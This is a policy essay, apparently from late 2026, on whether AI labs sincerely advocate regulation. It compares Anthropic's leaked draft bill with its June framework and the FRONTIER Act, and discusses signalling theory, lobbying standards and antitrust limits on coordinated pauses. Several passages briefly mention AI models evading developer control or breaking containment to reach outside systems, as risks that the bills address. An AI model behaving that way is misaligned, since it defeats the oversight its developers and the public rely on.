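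The text of the laws is a better answer than any of these. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a month earlier, puts its heavier duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. Sacks was mostly talking about protecting start-ups, and they are in the last column of the table, where the cost is zero. His argument works better for mid-sized labs, and for small companies that would pay more for a covered model if its developer passed on the cost of compliance.

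Anthropic's behaviour in Washington also fits the theory poorly, because a company hoping to capture a federal regulator would not normally begin by antagonising the people who would appoint one. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the federal ban on state AI laws, which irritated White House officials.

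Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money from start-ups. If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument about regulation, we would have to discount his argument too.

### Good motives and useful acts

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Kant thought this had no moral worth, but the shopkeeper still hasn't cheated the child. A promotional duty is mainly about whether someone has done what they owe, which is a separate question from whether their motive is admirable.

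A lab in a prisoner's dilemma also has a selfish reason to want a good rule, since a penalty that applies to every lab leaves it better off. Self-interest can't disqualify a call for regulation, because then no lab could do its part by promoting the law that would get it out of the dilemma.

The source of the gain matters more. In the dilemma, a lab gains because every lab holds back, itself included, while in Salop and Scheffman's model it gains because its rivals struggle and it carries on much as before. Suppose the factory owner who petitioned for filters also owns shares in a company that makes them. If the filters clean the river, the villagers have no reason to mind her profit. If she wants the law to require her company's brand when cheaper ones work equally well, her dividends come at her competitors' expense. And if she asks for a law that bars inspectors from opening the filters,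 she may profit while the river stays dirty.

Motives still help predict what someone will do next. A lab that supports audits because it already pays for them may lose interest when legislators propose a check it doesn't yet pay for, or one that could block a model release. In October 2026, outsiders had an unusual chance to see what Anthropic would ask for in a law it drafted itself.

### Three texts compared

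On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework was public, so anyone could check that claim. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act.

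| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Leaked draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or unsound reports and evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Present or impending risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale |
| Who blocks it | An agency or a court, as policymakers prefer | Commerce Department, without a court order | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
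| Evaluators | Independent, possibly licensed and paid from a common fund | Licensed by Commerce and hired by the lab | Registered with Commerce but not licensed; labs may pay them |
| Rulemaking | A possible role, with safeguards | Required within 180 days | Almost none |
| Preemption | Only if federal law matches the framework's strongest measures | New state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same subjects, and state orders suspending a model |

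Much of the press focused on the number 50. The draft required an imminent risk of harm on that scale, not the harm itself, though a hasty reader could miss this from typical headlines such as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and the June framework recommended a definition in line with SB 53, which also uses them. The figures may be too high, but they don't explain why the draft was weaker than the other two.

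The draft covered fewer kinds of danger than the FRONTIER Act. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The act also covers help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that commit crimes such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight.

Both bills also dropped a useful idea from the June framework, which would have let an agency act simply because a lab had not finished its reports or had given its evaluator too little time. It is much easier to prove that a report is missing than that a catastrophe is imminent. As one remedy, the framework suggested barring the lab from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, which would have given every lab a strong reason to finish its reports on time.

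### Who can stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model on a preliminary finding, without warning if the danger left no time for one. The order could last up to 45 days before the Secretary had to replace it with a final one. The company could ask the department for a hearing, but it could not go to court until the order was final, except on constitutional claims. A company that ignored an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and executives who wilfully ignored one could go to prison.

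Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. before blocking a model. Hashim (2026) explains in the Transformer newsletter article *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

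Invented numbers show why that could matter. If suspending a model for a month would cost $2 billion, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model would otherwise cause $200 billion of damage, waiting costs $10 billion on average, so the judge should suspend it. A judge who considers only the cost of the order would count $2 billion against suspension and nothing in favour of it. Calvin's objection is a little overstated, because the judge would reach this stage only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would be unlikely to forget it. But a law that lists only the costs of suspension still encourages a cautious judge to wait.

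Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved, because forty-five days without access to a court is a long time for a company that the government dislikes. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. In June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government used export controls to force it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

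This reason is self-serving, but people with no lab to protect have given it too. In July, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that a government with the power to approve AI models would probably punish politically disfavoured companies. A law that a president could use against one lab would also do little to slow the race, because the other labs would carry on.

But the June framework had already suggested a way to deal with both dangers. In an emergency, a suspension could take effect immediately and end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would limit the damage a hostile official could do, and the damage a dangerous model could do while lawyers argued about it. The draft left this option out. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, had asked for a power to block models, one that went beyond both current law and existing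 proposals in Congress. By October those proposals included the FRONTIER Act, and the draft was much weaker than that bill on blocking models.

News reports also emphasized a clause barring any other federal agency or official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which names the president. The clause does less harm in the FRONTIER Act because the one official who may act can do so immediately.

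### Who checks the checkers

Under the draft, labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act allows the same for its yearly auditors, so payment isn't the main difference either. Companies similarly hire and pay the auditors who inspect their books.

The difference is that verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would need a licence. To get one, an organisation would have to show Commerce that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the lab had ignored its advice. The threat of losing the licence would have to be the main incentive for verifiers to be careful, because the Act would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

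Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would have registered with Commerce but certified themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer labs "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If a lab can choose any registered evaluator, strict evaluators lose customers to lenient ones and eventually relax their standards or close. Anthropic might choose a demanding evaluator anyway, but the law would have to work for labs that wouldn't.

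Anthropic knew about this danger. The June framework called it "evaluator shopping" and proposed that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones to labs at random. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund so that they wouldn't depend on any one lab. It is hard to see why Anthropic's lawyers left out a licence requirement and random assignment, since neither would have been much of a burden if the company already intended to choose good evaluators.

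### Fixed rules and overridden states

Hashim reports that the draft would never have let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also have overridden state laws on the same subjects, only another Act of Congress could have tightened the rules. Clark had recently suggested that AI systems might be able to improve themselves fully as early as 2027. A company that thinks this is possible should want rules that officials can revise quickly.

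The FRONTIER Act is more flexible, since it would require Commerce to write minimum standards for safety plans and review them every year. But Commerce could only raise the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers, not lower them. If dangerous models became much cheaper to train, some would fall outside the law.

Both bills would override the states' frontier safety laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan confirms this for the FRONTIER Act. Hashim adds that Anthropic's draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Whether that is true depends on what state courts could do today, which no one has tested on a frontier model.

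Anthropic's biggest problem here is its own statement in June that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". The framework offered lighter and heavier enforcement options and allowed policymakers to begin with a lighter one, so relying on a court did not by itself make the draft inconsistent with it. But preemption required the strongest measures, and the draft overrode state law while taking lighter options. Alex Bores made much the same objection, which holds regardless of Anthropic's motives. As with Altman's 2023 testimony, the change was easy to see because the earlier call was precise.

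### What the critics said, and Anthropic's reply

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter on AI, considered it unacceptable for Anthropic to seek preemption from the outgoing Congress in return for some transparency and little enforcement. He concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of what the government might do to it than of the government being unable to restrain everyone.

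Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants rules that would barely constrain it, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's charge that it wants rules heavy enough to crush its competitors. Stigler's theory allows for both, since an industry can benefit from a barrier against newcomers or from a mild regulator that replaces a stricter one. But the draft fits Mowshowitz's version much better, because its weakest provisions, on blocking, evaluators and rulemaking, would have spared Anthropic's rivals just as much as Anthropic.

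Bullock took a middle position, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and giving Anthropic some credit for proposing a bill at all, which was more than other frontier labs had done. He accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a president could abuse. He also preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act in some respects, such as employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. Hashim likewise praised the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. But Bullock thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, and said that a bill introduced in October should go further than one introduced in July, because politics had moved towards safety since then.

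In July, Bullock had criticized the broader House package from which the FRONTIER Act came, in Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*. He considered the package the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws.

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied a few days after the leak, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. He said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft put its ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices. It did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and the ideas in Amodei's September essay on pacing were too new to include. The threshold came from existing California law, although Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it.

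Cimino defended the role of the courts by comparing it with laws on workplace safety and chemical hazards, which let a judge act quickly in an emergency. Mowshowitz replied that those laws deal with ordinary dangers, and that even the workplace law lets officials get a temporary order without notifying the employer first. Cimino also said that the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, the government could probably still have done what it did to Anthropic in June, and the draft would protect the company less than its critics suggested. But his claim is hard to reconcile with the clause barring every other agency from suspending a model.

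Cimino pointed to two changes Anthropic had made after the summer's incidents. A court could halt a model that a lab was using only internally, and labs would have to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use as a big improvement. It went further than earlier laws, but the FRONTIER Act had included it in July. He also complained that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would fall below the draft's thresholds. He is right about the power to block a model, but the new reporting duty seems to have been written for that kind of incident.

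The weakest part of Cimino's defence is the claim that the draft only translated existing ideas. A draft that did so would have kept the June condition on preemption, or left preemption out until the rest of the bill was strong enough. He more or less conceded this when he said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough", and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. These concessions matter because they would return to the states power over two things the draft had failed to require nationally.

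Anthropic does not seem to have published a revised text of the bill. On 5 November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, still described it as an early, private draft. Amodei's essay at the end of that month outlined a new plan instead.

### When to settle for a passable bill

Cimino gave a political reason for including preemption at all. He said some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass AI legislation that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. A lab that ignores them may write a perfect bill that never becomes law. State legislation offers some support for this caution. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around a fairly modest duty to carry out and publish a safety plan, while stricter state bills have tended to fail. California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 is one example.

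Settling is sensible if the better bill has little chance, but a federal compromise that preempts state laws also gives up protection people already have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state laws remove 3 units of risk and a compromise replacing them would remove 6. A stronger federal bill next year would remove 15, and if it fails, the state laws stay. Waiting is then better than settling if the stronger bill has more than a 25 per cent chance. At 40 per cent, waiting would remove 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 3 = 7.8 units on average, compared with 6 for the compromise. At 20 per cent, it would remove only 5.4.

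Delay makes settling more attractive, because something could go wrong during a year with weak rules. If dangerous systems may arrive in 2027, as Clark forecasts, Congress should pass a law soon, but not one that it would have to rewrite almost immediately.

Preemption forces this choice. Under a federal minimum like the one Trahan proposed in November, a modest bill adds to existing law and leaves room for a better one. Congress took a middle course on car exhaust in 1967, when it overrode most state standards but let California keep stricter ones, which other states later gained the right to copy.

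OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework raises a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. If Congress overrode state law on the day it passed such a plan, the state duties would disappear before anyone could enforce the federal ones.

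The odds of a stronger bill were also improving when Anthropic was circulating its draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* reported that the FRONTIER Act already had four cosponsors from both parties. The midterm elections were less than three weeks away, and Mowshowitz expected the House, and probably the Senate, to change hands, as both did. Anthropic could not have known the result, but it could have waited for it. The stronger bill already had Republican support, so it was not obvious that a weaker one was needed to get any bill passed.

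A lab's position also affects the odds. Legislators expect companies to ask for less regulation than campaigners do, and they often settle somewhere in between. When the lab best known for worrying about catastrophe proposes a mild bill, opponents of stricter rules can say that even Anthropic doesn't want more. Cimino's remark that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted does little to counter this, because a legislator who read only the draft could not know what was missing. If Anthropic gives up a licensing requirement at the start, a senator who supports the bill can't trade it away late in the negotiations to win the last few votes.

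Anthropic could have avoided some of this by publishing the draft with a list of what it had left out and why. Bores, Bullock and Calvin would have found the same faults while they were still easy to fix. Instead, the company promised to rewrite the preemption clause only after days of uninvited criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

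## What sincere advocacy for coordination would require

Legislators can only infer from a lab's statements and conduct whether it means what it says about regulation, and an insincere lab could easily copy some of these. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He was dismissing the labs' calls for a slowdown, but his question also suggests a way to test them. A lab gives better evidence of sincerity by backing a rule that would seriously harm its interests than by backing one that would hardly affect it.

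### What cheap talk can convey

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. It can still be informative. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can convey more information when the speaker and the listener want similar things.

Suppose the ideal strictness of an AI law is a number from 0 to 100. A lab knows the number, and a senator, who thinks every number equally likely, wants to match it. The lab would prefer a law 10 points milder. It can't credibly report the exact number, because if she believed its reports, it would subtract 10 points. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the most it can credibly tell her is whether the number is above or below 70. She then chooses the middle of the remaining range, which is 35 or 85. If the number is 80, the lab wants 70,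 which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully answers "above". If the lab wanted a law at least 25 points milder, she could learn nothing from what it said.

On this model, a lab can credibly warn Congress that AI is very dangerous even though its interests differ somewhat from the public's. Its advice on exactly how strict the law should be deserves less trust.

A promise of restraint can also be hard to believe, a problem Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin discuss in *Cheap Talk* (1996). In the assurance game, a lab that announces restraint has good reason to keep its word if its rival believes it. But a lab that plans to race would also like its rival to believe it will hold back, because it gets 3 if the rival holds back and only 2 if the rival races. The rival therefore can't tell from the announcement alone whether the lab plans to race.

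### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is an act that an insincere speaker would lose too much by imitating. The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government that mobilises its army sinks costs, since it pays for the mobilisation whatever happens next. A president who publicly vows to defend an ally ties his hands, since voters will punish him if he backs down, but not otherwise. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

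Delaying a model hurts a lab immediately, while promising to support a named bill commits it to future action. A sincere lab should find the promise easy to make, because it expects to keep it. But the promise is credible only if breaking it would hurt the lab. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Nine months later, it completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the reversal evidently didn't bother investors much.

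Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. The report added instalment costs, which the speaker keeps incurring over time, and reducible costs, which the speaker bears at first but may later recover. A lab that gives outside evaluators permanent access incurs an instalment cost. The cost of better security is partly reducible, since customers value security.

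"Decoding Intentions" praised Anthropic for holding back its first Claude model until another company had released a similar product. It described OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 as a less effective signal, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

A sacrifice may also do no good. A lab could prove that it cared about something by destroying $1 billion of its own money, but that would not make a law more likely. Since a promotional duty is a duty to make a law more likely, the most useful signals are those that also help to pass it or reduce the danger in the meantime.

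### How far an act should change a senator's mind

Suppose a senator thinks a lab is as likely to be sincere about regulation as not. She also assumes that 90 per cent of sincere labs would testify in favour of regulation, and that 80 per cent of insincere ones would too, because testifying is good publicity. Out of 100 sincere and 100 insincere labs, 170 would testify, and 90 of those would be sincere. If the lab testifies, the chance that it is sincere is therefore about 53 per cent, barely higher than the 50 per cent she started with.

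Now suppose a bill would cost the labs a lot, and that 60 per cent of sincere labs and 10 per cent of insincere ones would back it. If the lab backs the bill, the chance that it is sincere is 60 out of 70, or about 86 per cent. Backing the bill is stronger evidence of sincerity than testifying, because sincere labs are six times as likely as insincere ones to back it but only about 1.1 times as likely to testify.

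If the lab doesn't back the bill, the chance that it is sincere falls to 40 out of 130, or about 31 per cent. That is reason for suspicion but not certainty, since four in ten sincere labs would also decline to back it, perhaps because they think the bill has a serious flaw.

Support for a bill that only requires what labs already do is much weaker evidence of sincerity. If 60 per cent of sincere labs and half of insincere ones would back such a bill, a lab's support would raise the chance that it is sincere from 50 per cent to just 55 per cent. Repeated testimony doesn't add much evidence either, because a lab that is willing to give one speech is usually willing to give ten. If each speech were independent evidence, ten would raise the chance to 76 per cent.

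### A standard from climate lobbying

Investors have faced a similar problem with companies that endorsed the Paris climate agreement while they, or their trade associations, lobbied against climate laws. In March 2022 the Swedish pension fund AP7, BNP Paribas Asset Management and the Church of England Pensions Board launched the 14-point Global Standard on Responsible Corporate Climate Lobbying. To follow it, a company must publicly commit to lobby in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and make its board responsible for keeping that commitment. Every year it must publish a review of its own lobbying and that of its trade associations. If an association works against the goal, the company must act, and may eventually have to leave the association.

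Companies can leave their trade associations, and some did before the standard existed. Shell left an American refiners' association over climate policy in 2019, and Total left the American Petroleum Institute in 2021.

Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors, includes climate lobbying in its assessments of large emitters. The think tank InfluenceMap grades companies' climate lobbying from A+ to F. Its analysts collect consultation responses, letters and executives' statements, and rate each piece of evidence on a five-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting climate policy. They then combine these ratings with scores for the company's trade associations.

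In *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023), InfluenceMap examined nearly 300 of the world's largest companies and judged 58 per cent to be at risk of "net zero greenwash" because their lobbying didn't match their climate commitments. InfluenceMap assessed the companies' lobbying on climate policy, not their compliance with all 14 points of the standard. But the result suggests that a public commitment is a poor guide to what a company asks legislators for.

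AI has no equivalent of the 1.5°C goal, so scorers would have to compare each lab's lobbying with its own published calls for regulation. A lab could then score well by calling for very little. Scorers could avoid this by also rating how strong those calls are.

### Six requirements for a lab

A lab that says it wants a binding rule could reasonably be expected to meet six requirements.

1. Publish or endorse specific legislative text.
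2. Support the strongest bill that has a real chance of passing.
3. Disclose what it asks legislators for.
4. Keep its allies and political money consistent with its public position.
5. Make a conditional offer to slow down that its rivals could accept.
6. Take steps in the meantime that outsiders can verify.

Supporting specific legislative text constrains a lab, because anyone can compare the text with what the lab does later. A lab can endorse someone else's bill instead of writing its own, which avoids some of the suspicion of regulatory capture. If it does write a bill, it should publish it before showing it privately to legislators.

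How strong a bill can be and still have a chance of passing depends on who has to vote for it. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even with every Democrat in favour, a bill that Trump vetoed would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The permanent ban on superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is stricter than the other bills but unlikely to get those votes. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has a better chance, particularly if Obernolte agrees to the changes. It would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. A lab could probably help that bill more by persuading Obernolte to accept the changes than by publishing another essay.

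OpenAI took a looser approach in September 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company supported both the Obernolte–Trahan framework and a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks, and added "Whatever we can get through". Supporting any bill is better than opposing them all, but it gives legislators no reason to choose a strong one.

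Sincere advocacy requires disclosure because American lobbying reports don't show which side a company took. Reporters had to rely on documents the companies hadn't published to learn what OpenAI had asked of European officials in 2022 and what Anthropic had drafted in 2026. A lab could publish its letters, proposed amendments and draft bills within 30 days of sending them, leaving out trade secrets but not its position on the bill. Legislators sometimes want confidential technical advice, and the delay would protect most of those conversations.

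The fourth requirement applies the earlier rule that a company is responsible for what it funds, what it directs, and what it could disown but doesn't. Following the climate standard, the lab would list its trade associations each year, compare their positions on AI bills with its own, ask them to change any positions that conflict, and leave if a serious conflict continued. It would do the same for political committees. Without this requirement, a scorer who read only OpenAI's letters would miss its president's donations to the campaign against Alex Bores.

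A conditional offer is the only one of the six that could slow several labs without a law. To be useful, it has to specify what would trigger the slowdown, which work would stop, who would check compliance, and when the slowdown would end. Its conditions also have to be achievable. Suppose each rival has an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting. An offer that requires three rivals to all accept has about a 51 per cent chance of taking effect, and one that requires six has about a 26 per cent chance. A lab that requires every developer in the world to accept risks very little, because its offer is very unlikely to take effect.

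Anthropic came close to such an offer in June 2026, when its research institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This partly repairs the policy Anthropic adopted in February, which contained no commitment for rivals to match. But an expectation is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic thought a meaningful pause needed labs in several countries. This is reasonable, since a pause by American labs alone would let Chinese labs gain ground. However, Amodei puts the American lead at up to six to twelve months, which could leave room for a short American pause.

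Finally, verifiable steps by a lab reduce the danger while Congress debates and show rivals what the lab is willing to do. The best steps leave evidence that outsiders can examine. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such evaluators could confirm that a lab had stopped a training run, so others wouldn't have to rely on the lab's word.

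### What antitrust law allows

A rival that wanted to accept a conditional offer would first have to consult its lawyers, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms (the "rule of reason"). But they treat a few kinds as illegal without this weighing, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead points out that an agreement among labs to stop developing and releasing models closely resembles one of these.

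Even under the rule of reason, the labs might lose. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. The labs would have to persuade a court that competition in AI is an exception.

The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. A lab that pauses by itself makes no agreement, so it faces little risk. A formal pact between labs is the riskiest arrangement. As a middle option, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, though a court might still see a joint restraint. The commitments, notices and inspections that would let labs trust one another are also good evidence that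 they have an agreement.

A published conditional offer is legally ambiguous too, because a plaintiff could argue that the offer and a rival's response amounted to a deal. The labs could ask the Justice Department to review their plan beforehand. But a favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and a company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

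A law that required every lab to stop at the same threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. This supports the labs' claim that they need legislation. A narrower law could also help by permitting them to coordinate. In July 2026, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of models.

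To qualify for the exemption, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they coordinated a delay, and describe the risk and the scope of the restriction. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any purpose other than reducing the risk was insubstantial. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the overall risk.

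The covered risks include help with biological and other weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to these dangers. A pause of the kind Anthropic described in June could therefore qualify. Proving an exclusive purpose might be the hardest part, since the leading lab in a coordinated pause would usually have a commercial reason to keep its rivals where they were. The bill would also keep the notices confidential, which makes sense for the details of a weapon risk but means the public could not learn from them which labs had promised to slow down.

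The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists Google, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the bill's supporters, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

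Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who fear that it would strengthen the largest developers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging". His suspicion is reasonable for an open-ended waiver, but less so for the Banks–Schiff bill, which puts the burden of proof on the companies.

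Lehane, however, said that OpenAI needed no waiver for the safety talks it had been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, the talks seem to have been about cooperation on safety rather than a halt, so he and Amodei could both be right. Antitrust law gives labs a fair excuse for not signing a joint pause, but it doesn't excuse them from supporting a bill that would permit one or from slowing down on their own.

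### Whether this asks too much of a company

A lab that met all six requirements might lose customers to one that met none. But the first four don't take any engineers away from model development. They require a lab to write clearly, publish its letters, and stop paying for campaigns against its own stated position. The conditional offer requires almost nothing of a lab unless rivals accept it, and then they slow down too. Only the last requirement slows a lab while its rivals continue, and how much it demands can depend on what the lab can sustain.

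The political risk is more serious. Anthropic has already lost Pentagon business after a dispute with the Trump administration, and an official who dislikes a lab's lobbying can cause problems for the lab. This could excuse a lab from leading a public campaign for a bill the president opposes, but it should still tell legislators honestly which bill it thinks best.

Executives also have obligations to shareholders, but Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders who invested in such a company can't reasonably expect it to pursue profit alone.

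Responsible conduct may also benefit a lab more than the objection assumes. Amodei writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of particular safety practices. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. If he is right, a lab sacrifices less by acting responsibly than it seems to, so its good conduct is weaker evidence of sincerity. That matters little for the lab's duty to help, which applies whether or not helping requires sacrifice.

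### Anthropic's proposals and delay

In his September essay, Amodei asked for more time to study and fix models before they became much more powerful. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing.

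The table compares the two using details from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | Under the proposed law | Anthropic's voluntary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release, and when a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Has begun to assess training and internal use |
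| Testing and audits | By government or licensed outsiders, with a power to block unacceptable risks | Already tests models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to that of employees | Evaluators have started work |
| Limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve later ones, or longer if the agency decides | Trial wait of 14 days |
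| Pacing | Authorities can block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities | Next model's pretraining delayed by at least six weeks |

Amodei's call was specific by the standards of 2023, since it named duties, testers and a power to block models. It mainly lacks an exact definition of a company at or near the frontier. He also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, which was a clear improvement on the draft that leaked in October, and he wanted companies to stay liable for carelessness even if they followed the new rules. He promised to prioritize advocating for such a law, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

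Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about state law and liability but worried that labs could satisfy the first two principles without changing much. He noted that Anthropic had written a safety framework for California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own. A determined company could write a risk report that looked thorough but revealed little. Embedded evaluators might catch this if they had enough access and the law let them publish what they found.

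Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. These would help his plan, because a larger lead over China would give American labs more room to slow down. But most of the burden would fall on Nvidia, equipment makers and Chinese developers. Endorsing Trahan's bill just as plainly would be better evidence of sincerity, because that bill would bind Anthropic.

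The delay is a stronger signal than any of this. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Dozens of technical staff have moved to this kind of work, and more than 100 others are due to join them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be about half its lead.

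Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This doesn't prove that the delay cost nothing, because share prices respond to many things, and the same essay described how Claude was helping Anthropic to replace software it used to buy. But the rise makes it harder to argue that investors will desert a lab if it slows down briefly.

The six-week delay also has to be weighed against the speed of Anthropic's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if the company made no progress for six weeks, it would make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old speed. Small-scale research did continue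 during the delay.

Critics can fairly object that outsiders cannot verify the delay. They have no independent record that pretraining was due to start in November, or that Anthropic would have been ready. An insincere lab could describe an ordinary schedule slip as restraint. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, but outsiders cannot verify that either.

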